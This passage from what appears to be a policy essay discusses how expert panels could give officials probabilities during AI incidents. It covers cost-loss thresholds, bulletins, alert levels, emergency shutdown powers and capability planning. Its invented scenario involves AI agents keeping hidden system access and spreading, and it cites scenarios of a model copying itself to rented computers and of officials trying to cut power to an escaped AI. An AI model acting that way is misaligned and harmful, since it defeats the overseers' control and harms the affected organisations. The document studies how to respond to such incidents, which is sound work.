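In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists, including Boschi, of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The judge faulted them for a superficial assessment of the risk and for misleading reassurance, though headlines around the world said that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Nobody went to prison while the appeals continued. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis' sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome a year later. A court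 acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

In the end, the official who gave the reassurance was held responsible for it. That seems fair to the scientists, but it didn't help the people deciding where to sleep, who never got the scientists' real view. An international commission that the Italian government set up afterwards concluded that such signs can raise the short-term chance of a large earthquake a hundredfold or more, while usually leaving it below 1% a day. A risk much higher than usual but still very low would not have justified evacuating the city, though it might have justified spending a night in the car.

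Nobody should speak for an AI panel until the round has finished and members have checked the text. A facilitator, perhaps one who is off duty, is the natural spokesperson because facilitators have no estimate of their own to defend. Officials should announce their decisions in their own names and attach the panel's full bulletin. They shouldn't summon the panel to support a message they have already chosen.

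*Hazard communication by volcanologists*, which draws on a survey of 33 experienced volcanologists and interviews with 18 of them, calls for quality standards strong enough to withstand scrutiny in court. Without such standards, decision-makers' demands may unduly influence scientists' assessments. A government that appoints an AI panel should probably also protect the panel's members from being sued over honest estimates, or few good people will agree to serve.

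### When nobody knows enough

Some researchers think single probabilities are the wrong tool for AI risk. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes this case by separating randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the sides. Probability suits randomness, but Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk.

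Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn gives three different answers to the question of whether a star will come up:

- **Belief**, the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6, because you know of one star.
- **Plausibility**, what remains after removing the evidence against, is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank.
- **Probability**, judged from the sides you have seen, is 1/3.

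An expert's view then becomes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and plausibility is *C* + *I*. Lohn calculates the probability as:

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

A single probability can hide how much evidence a member has seen. In the invented incident, a member with *C* = 0.18, *N* = 0.72 and *I* = 0.10 has a probability of 0.20 and a plausibility of 0.28. A member with *C* = 0.02, *N* = 0.08 and *I* = 0.90 also has a probability of 0.20, but a plausibility of 0.92. The first has seen a good deal of evidence, most of it reassuring, while the second has seen almost none. Lohn shows that two groups could have the same belief in an AI catastrophe while their probabilities differed by a factor of 250, because they disagreed about the evidence *against* it and about how much they didn't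 know.

One problem with the method is that its formula leaves out ignorance. If the second member split the 0.90 evenly between "yes" and "no", the probability would be 0.47 instead of 0.20, and the evidence doesn't determine which treatment is right. Combining several people's judgments is also difficult. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, it is about 0.04 under one standard rule and 0.03 under another. Those rules are for experts with independent evidence, which panel members mostly don't have. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging.

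Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results, and that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probability because analysts have had less practice with them. The brief also offers no way to score belief and plausibility, so a panel that used them alone would lose most of its means of finding its own mistakes.

A more basic reply is that decisions imply a probability even when nobody writes one down. An official who refuses to spend $1 million to prevent a $10 million loss is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 10%. It is better for experts to argue about that figure openly than for an official to choose it by accident. The figure may still be poorly founded, and someone who knows how uncertain it is may sensibly look for a cheap precaution or more evidence first, which is a reason to publish the uncertainty alongside the number.

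Lohn's brief still recommends that policymakers ask for probabilities, but adds two questions about how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. It also accepts that methods built for randomness often suit computer break-ins, which are common enough to provide statistics. Lohn's objection is therefore much stronger against a forecast of human extinction by 2100 than against a 72-hour forecast of whether known agents will enter another network. A panel could include the two questions when it collects private answers, which would add a few minutes.

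### A one-page bulletin

Here is what officials might receive in the invented incident after the first quiet day. First containment was at 8 a.m. on Monday, and the five members have given the same answers for the next 72 hours as for the first 72.

| Item | Bulletin (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the agents keep their access and get into another organisation's systems between 8 a.m. Tuesday and 8 a.m. Friday? |
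| Probability | 0.20, or one in five |
| Members' answers | From 0.05 to 0.60. All five members answered |
| Assumptions | The company keeps to its plan. The developer leaves its other agents running |
| Change since the last round | None, because members have seen no significant new evidence. For the original period, which ends at 8 a.m. Thursday, the chance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.14, but only because less time remains |
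| Confidence | Low. The company expects to finish searching its backup systems by noon, and the result could move the estimate to 0.15 or 0.40 |
| Main dissent | One member says 0.60. This member thinks the backups probably contain a login that the agents can still use, and that agents able to hide this well would spread quickly |
| What would raise it | Another working account, or a report from another organisation of a login or server name linked to the agents |
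| What would lower it | A complete search by outside investigators that finds nothing |
| Latest evidence | 8 a.m. Tuesday |
| Expiry | 10 a.m. Wednesday, or immediately if any event that forces an extra round occurs |

The confidence line uses Friedman and Zeckhauser's meaning of confidence, and its figures follow from the event tree (0.5 for keeping access, then 0.4 for spreading). Suppose members also think there is a 20% chance that the search will find an account the agents can use. If it does, the agents certainly have access, so the chance of spread is 0.40 until somebody closes the account. If it doesn't, the chance of access falls to 0.375 and the chance of spread to 0.15. The weighted average is (0.2 × 0.40) + (0.8 × 0.15), or 0.20, which matches the original estimate of 0.5 × 0.4. An official can see from this that waiting until noon may be worthwhile, if it is safe.

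The members' range shows only how far five people disagree, and they could all agree and be wrong. Officials could misread it as a margin of error, so the bulletin labels the range as the members' answers and keeps it apart from the confidence line.

The dissent needs a reason as well as a number, because 0.60 alone gives an official nothing to check. Here the reason lets the official ask the company about logins in its backups. Any shortened version also has to keep the dissent. In October 2002 the secret American estimate of Iraq's weapons recorded that the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling evidence of a full effort to build nuclear weapons. The public version, released the same month, didn't mention that the bureau disagreed. If an official wants a version of the panel's bulletin that fits in a text message, the facilitator should write it and include the probability,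 the period, the dissent and the expiry time.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Real announcements are usually much vaguer. In late 2026, AI companies privately told the US government that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography (mathematical methods for keeping data secret and proving who sent it) that protects the internet. On 2 December, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three main American bodies for cybersecurity, announced their assessment that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. Strictly speaking, that rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so it would be true even if an attack on a few important targets were days away.

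The same day, NSA (2026) urged owners of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It called the discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computing, a "significant threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for "urgent action", but its chief technology officer told journalists that there was "no immediate threat" and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public", and that the companies were bringing forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

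These positions can all be right at once. Replacing cryptography takes years, and NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so even a small chance of an attack soon could justify starting now. But readers had to work that out for themselves. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts stressed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

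Neither the American agencies' assessment nor the companies' statement attached a probability or a time period to "immediate". An organisation setting its own timetable could only guess from what others were doing. The two companies were aiming for mid-2027, while Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

The agencies could have used a bulletin to state how likely it was that anyone would use one of the weaknesses against a real system by the end of January 2027, and by the end of 2027, without naming an algorithm or describing a method. Publishing those probabilities might show adversaries how close the defenders think an attack is, and if an attack were kept secret, nobody might be able to establish that it had happened. These are decent reasons to send the probabilities only to officials and the operators of important systems, but not to withhold from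 the public a definition of "immediate" and a date for the next assessment.

The choice of spokesperson also mattered. The British official referred people to NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, should speak for the government. NSA collects foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it may benefit when other people's cryptography is weak. Some people will therefore wonder what NSA has left out, even when its reassurances are accurate.

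## From the panel's number to a decision

On Tuesday morning in the invented incident, an official has a bulletin giving the panel's estimate of 0.20 and must decide whether the company should suspend an online service that links its systems to its customers' systems. A 72-hour suspension would cost $2 million. It would keep the agents out of other organisations, preventing a $20 million loss if they would otherwise have spread. The panel's estimate assumes that the company leaves the service running.

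### The cost–loss rule

Call the cost of acting *C*, the loss that acting avoids *L*, and the probability of that loss *p*. Acting costs *C* whatever happens. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when:

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

The panel's estimate of 0.20 is above the threshold of 0.10 (2/20), so the rule favours suspending the service. Leaving it running has an expected loss of $4 million (0.20 × $20 million), twice the $2 million cost of suspending it. The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström worked out this rule in the 1920s, and weather forecasters still use it for choices such as whether to salt the roads before a possible frost.

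The answer depends on the other two numbers as much as on the panel's:

| Change to the invented example | Cost | Loss avoided | Threshold | Choice at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $20 million | 0.10 | Suspend |
| More customers depend on the service | $5 million | $20 million | 0.25 | Keep running |
| The agents have other routes, so suspension prevents only 40% of the loss | $2 million | $8 million | 0.25 | Keep running |
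| One of the customers runs a power grid | $2 million | $100 million | 0.02 | Suspend |

People easily forget that *L* is the loss the action would prevent, which may be much less than the loss they fear.

The official can also use the threshold to judge whether the panel's disagreement matters. The members' answers ran from 0.05 to 0.60. If a power grid is at risk, all five answers are above the threshold, so nobody needs to settle who is right. At a threshold of 0.25, the members split three to two, and the official should read the dissent carefully. It is better for officials to work out their threshold before the round but not tell the members, who might otherwise adjust their answers to fall on the side they prefer.

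The rule doesn't account for who pays. If only $4 million of the $20 million loss would fall on the company, its own threshold is 2/4, or 0.50. At a probability of 0.20, keeping the service running would therefore be the right financial choice for the company. A government can fix this mismatch by ordering the suspension or helping to pay for it, but a better probability estimate won't. The official also has to choose the dollar value of a death or a cancelled operation, because the rule doesn't provide one.

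### Whether to wait for another round

Waiting is worthwhile only if the next round could change the choice and the harm risked in the meantime is smaller than the benefit of a better choice. The bulletin gives enough information to check both conditions. The estimate will move to 0.40 if the search of the company's backups, due by noon, finds an account the agents can use (a 20% chance), and to 0.15 if it doesn't.

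Both of those are above 0.10, so the official would suspend the service either way. Waiting until noon gains nothing and leaves the service open for another four hours, at an expected loss of about $0.25 million.

With a suspension that costs $3.5 million, the threshold is 0.175 and the search matters, because a clean result would now justify leaving the service alone. These are the expected costs in millions of dollars, if the danger is constant and the company can't close the account quickly:

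| Choice | If the search finds an account (20%) | If it doesn't (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend at 8 a.m. | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Wait until noon | 4.06 | 3.00 | 3.21 |
| Wait until the next day's round | 6.63 | 3.00 | 3.73 |

The $4.06 million is the $3.5 million cost of the suspension plus the expected loss from a 2.8% chance that the agents have already spread by noon. After a full day, that chance rises to about 16%. So it's worth waiting four hours for the search, but not 24 hours for the panel to meet again.

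The table assumes that the company pays the full $3.5 million however late the suspension starts. If the cost instead built up evenly by the hour, suspending the service only until noon would cost about $0.19 million and avoid about $0.25 million in expected losses, so it would be better than waiting. Officials can often take a cheap, reversible step while they wait for more evidence, but they tend to think they must choose between acting and waiting.

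### Advice only

In the simplest arrangement, the panel sends its bulletin and the official decides what to do. One advantage is that the official may know things the panel doesn't, such as that a hospital has surgery planned that afternoon. Another is that voters or shareholders can hold the official responsible. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, favored this arrangement at a conference in June 2026, saying she wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with human judgment and responsibility after that (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

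Britain's experience in the pandemic shows that the arrangement can fail even when the advice is good. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised ministers, drawing partly on SPI-M-O's modelling. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, found that SAGE produced high-quality advice extremely quickly. But ministers didn't give SAGE clear objectives, which limited the advice's usefulness.

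This is another form of the cost–loss problem. Scientists who don't know what ministers are trying to protect, or what they would give up to protect it, can't tell which probabilities matter. They may start guessing what ministers would tolerate, and so make part of the decision themselves.

SAGE also gave its advice as a consensus. A busy minister can use a consensus more easily than a page of competing opinions, but it shows little of the disagreement among the advisers. The Inquiry's first report, on preparations before 2020, found groupthink among advisers and recommended "red teams" of outsiders to challenge them. Ministers told the public that they were "following the science", which the Inquiry criticised for blurring the line between advice and decision. In the short run, the phrase lets ministers share the blame and gives scientists influence, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible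 for the choice.

The Inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have prevented about 23,000 (48%) of the deaths in England's first wave. Critics have disputed that model. The Inquiry also thought that earlier, milder restrictions might have made a full lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. This supports acting at a lower threshold, while the available actions would still cause little disruption.

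Before its first round, an AI panel that only advises should ask officials what they are trying to prevent and which actions they are considering.

### Alert levels

The panel's judgment could instead set a public alert level. Thousands of organisations could then act on plans they made in advance, without each having to read a bulletin.

Volcano observatories have long done this, with mixed results. New Zealand's scale runs from 0 to 5, and on 18 November 2019 scientists raised Whakaari to level 2, the highest level for a volcano that isn't erupting. Tour companies kept taking visitors there. The volcano erupted on 9 December with 47 people on the island, and 22 of them died. The level measured how restless the volcano was, not how likely it was to kill somebody that day, and no rule closed the island at level 2. On Montserrat, by contrast, each hazard level determines which zones people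 may enter.

Britain's terrorism threat level is closer to what an AI panel would need because it rests on a judgment about people who are hiding. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a group of analysts from several agencies, sets the level for international terrorism without seeking ministers' approval. "Substantial" means an attack is likely, "severe" means it is highly likely, and "critical" means it is highly likely in the near future.

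The day after the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, the analysts raised the threat level to critical, and ministers separately decided to put soldiers on the streets. Four days later the analysts lowered the level. Ministers could not have changed it themselves, whether to look tough or to reassure tourists.

This separation is the best feature of the British system, and an AI panel should copy it. The levels are less impressive. "Severe" has no time horizon and covers any attack, from a stabbing by one person to a bomb on a plane. In the two decades after the government first published the level in 2006, it mostly moved between substantial and severe, so the public learned very little from it.

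A single alert level also can't suit people whose thresholds differ. In the invented incident, one company would suspend a service at 0.20 and another would not. If "amber" covers everything from 0.10 to 0.30, a company with a threshold of 0.25 can't tell whether the risk has reached it. An alert level is useful for telling many people to get ready, but anyone facing an expensive decision needs the number.

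### Agreed triggers

In the third arrangement, officials and the company agree beforehand that the company will suspend the service if the panel's probability of spread exceeds 0.10. This leaves no decision to make on the day, so nobody has to find a minister at 3 a.m., and arguments about the cost can't delay the suspension for six hours. Officials and the company also set the threshold while they are calm and before they know whose business will suffer.

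Some AI developers have made promises of this kind, called "if-then commitments", to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues give these commitments some credit for not requiring anyone to predict *when* a danger will come. But they also note that developers have published very different thresholds, that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one, and that disagreement over where a threshold lies can block action altogether.

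Another problem with a trigger based on a probability is that members know how their answers will affect the decision. If a panel of five reports its median, that figure exceeds 0.10 only when at least three members answer above 0.10, so the round becomes a majority vote on whether to suspend the service. The member at 0.20 in the invented panel could reverse the result by saying 0.09, which would lower the median to 0.10. The facilitator would not be able to tell whether 0.09 was an honest estimate.

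Small changes in the panel's estimate can also reverse the decision repeatedly. If the estimates on successive days were 0.11, 0.09 and 0.11, the company would switch its service off, on and off again. It can prevent most of this by setting a lower threshold, say 0.05, for ending the action than for starting it.

Automatic triggers work best for cheap, reversible steps. When hours matter, signs agreed in advance are better triggers than the panel's probability. Anything expensive or hard to undo should stay with an official who has the bulletin and must sign the decision. An official who goes against the panel's number should write down why, because otherwise nobody can learn afterwards whether the panel or the official had the better judgment.

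### Most alarms will be false

A threshold of 0.10 will lead to many unnecessary suspensions. If the panel is well calibrated and the company suspends its service every time the panel estimates the risk at 0.20, four in five suspensions will turn out to be unnecessary. Over five such incidents, the company spends $10 million and avoids $20 million in losses on average, so the policy is worthwhile. But there is a 33% chance that all five suspensions are unnecessary, and a finance director would then probably be reluctant to approve a sixth.

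In the spring of 1973 there were signs that Egypt might attack Israel. Eli Zeira, Israel's head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, took the signs more seriously, and the army went on a costly alert. No war came, and Zeira's reputation grew because he had been right. Egypt's president may have considered attacking in May and put it off, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

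In early October the signs returned, and Zeira again said the probability of war was low. His analysts believed that Egypt wouldn't fight until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. A firm warning from an Egyptian source reached Israel only in the early hours of 6 October. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. that day, before most of Israel's reserves had reached the front. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

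Scholars disagree about how much the false alarm in the spring contributed. Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of the war, puts more blame on Zeira personally and argues that he let his superiors believe special listening devices were switched on when they weren't. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, called for Zeira's removal and for other agencies to make their own estimates, to end military intelligence's near-monopoly.

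The word "low" was also part of the problem. "Low probability" may have been a fair description of the evidence and still a bad reason not to call up the reserves. If calling them up does a fiftieth as much harm as a surprise attack would (an illustrative ratio), mobilisation is justified whenever the chance of war is above 2%, so a 5% chance is enough.

Research suggests that the "cry wolf" effect is real but smaller than officials fear. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornado warnings with casualties. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But residents had little idea of their county's actual rate, so it is unclear how the effect works.

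LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment that was almost a pure cost–loss problem. With advice from a computer, people decided whether to pay for salting a town's roads before a possible freeze, and faced a large penalty if they guessed wrong. Those who got many false alarms followed the advice less. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference, but adding the probability of a freeze improved both people's decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. Someone told that the chance is one in five has less reason to feel cheated when nothing happens. The participants were students playing a game for winnings, but the experiment supports sending officials the panel's number.

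The panel can also account for lost trust, because unnecessary suspensions make people less willing to listen. If each one does *F* worth of damage, the threshold becomes (*C* + *F*)/(*L* + *F*). If *F* is $1 million, the threshold in the invented example rises from 0.10 to 3/21, or about 0.14. A judgment of 0.20 still favours suspension.

### The PHP flaws

The largest recent test came on 21 October 2026, when the PHP Foundation released emergency repairs for two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites. Researchers had used AI to turn the flaws into working attacks. Alion (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* that British, EU and American agencies advised organisations that couldn't install the repairs at once to consider taking their systems offline. The Wikimedia Foundation took several of its systems offline, and some people briefly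 couldn't reach parts of Wikipedia. McElroy (2026) reported in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* that Britain took down dozens of official websites.

All this happened before anyone had seen a mass attack, and none came. By the next day, the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had seen none succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Japanese banks and airlines had already taken services offline. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency admitted that his staff had expected the attackers to move much faster. Officials rarely say publicly that a forecast was wrong, but unfortunately this one apparently didn't include a number.

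On 23 October, dozens of experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that no attempt had succeeded, and one security firm had already retracted a report of a successful attack. By 29 October, another firm had counted at least six successful attacks, and a third alleged that a Chinese group had broken into servers linked to the US government (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). A panel that was asked on 21 October about "mass attacks within 72 hours" should have lowered its estimate by the 23rd but kept open a separate question about a few skilled attackers choosing valuable targets.

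In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. Whittaker (2026), who had expected a wave of attacks, attributes its absence in *PHP had a rough week for security* to months of quiet work to get fixes to the biggest hosting companies first, and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. We can't infer from the quiet outcome or the good preparation how dangerous the situation looked that Wednesday to somebody with an unpatched server.

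Under the cost–loss rule, whether closing was right depended on the website. A charity that loses $500 by closing its site for a day and would pay $50,000 to clean up after a break-in has a threshold of 1%, and it was surely right to close. A bank that loses $5 million a day offline and risks $50 million has a threshold of 10%, which makes the decision much harder. It was therefore sensible to leave the decision to each organisation, but without a probability, each had to guess whether its risk was above its threshold.

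### Who could act on a judgment about AI

An AI developer can act fastest, since it can stop its agents without asking anyone. It may also have the least reason to stop them, because the interruption disrupts its own work while much of the harm falls on others. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff first advised that the test needn't stop. With a panel's number, they would at least have had something to show a manager.

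National bodies mostly advise. The US cyber agency CISA put the PHP flaws on its list of exploited vulnerabilities, which gave federal agencies a deadline for repairs, but it could only urge private companies to fix them too. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but isn't a regulator. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing, though that is unlikely to happen within 72 hours. Governments can sometimes improvise, as the US government did in June 2026 when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

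Several American politicians want a legal power designed for AI emergencies. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom of California recommended that the state be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and to cap the use of AI models to design their own successors (Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026)). The recommendations have no legal force, but Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

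The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would create an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). As of 4 December, neither it nor the rival federal bills had become law.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgment, and that the published summaries don't specify what evidence would meet them. Kevin Frazier similarly complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it is unclear who would use such a power, what they would switch off and when that would be justified. He also warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that fear of AI could make emergency powers seem normal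 before an emergency occurs.

A standing panel could help prevent officials from declaring an emergency on a hunch. The law could require an official to obtain the panel's judgment before ordering a shutdown, or within a few hours of it if there was no time, and to publish the panel's number afterwards. The order could lapse after 72 hours unless the panel, in a new round, and a judge both supported extending it. Writing a threshold such as 0.10 into the law would go too far, because the five panelists would face enormous pressure to land on one side of it.

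Officials also need a way to carry out an order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the most obvious way to stop an escaped system, cutting its electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly and lawfully today. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent cases backup power kept data centres going after they lost grid power. If the company refused to help, officials would realistically have to go to court. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who decides and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

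Doubts like these raise the threshold, just as the agents' other routes did in the invented example. If a $2 million shutdown order has only a 40% chance of working in time, the threshold is again 0.25. The panel's estimate of 0.20 would then be too low to justify the order, though officials would have given it if they had trusted it to work.

### Building capabilities instead

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, argue that governments often can't estimate the probability of harm from AI with any confidence and shouldn't wait to act until they can. They would rather policymakers put their effort into reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt.

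Mengesha and colleagues develop this view furthest. They object that likelihood rankings leave out the dangers that matter here. Britain's national risk assessment, for example, excludes emerging risks more than two years away and anything less likely than once in 100,000 years. They instead start from a scenario, such as an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers, and ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need. Planners can answer those questions without knowing how likely the scenario is.

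Raters assess 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or mobilising institutions. For each scenario, they judge whether a capability applies, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what damage it would do to others. A government can then sort the results by any rule it chooses. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, while a stricter rule counts only those that would stop the crisis.

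In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the strict rule, under which mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system were especially demanding, and some needed 12 of the 13 capabilities rated. If the pattern holds, a government could start building capabilities before settling how likely the scenarios are. But the team treats the ranking as tentative, because it did the ratings itself, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and rated none more than twice.

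The method still involves assumptions about likelihood. A government can't afford all 65 capabilities, and ranking them by how many scenarios each one helps with gives every scenario equal weight, which is probably wrong. Mengesha and colleagues accept that users could add weights based on forecasts, but warn that this would introduce biases.

Preparation can also make the official's choice on Tuesday morning much easier. If the company had rehearsed the suspension and built a substitute for its customers, suspending might cost $0.5 million instead of $2 million. The threshold would then drop to 0.025, and all five members' answers would be above it, including the lowest, 0.05.
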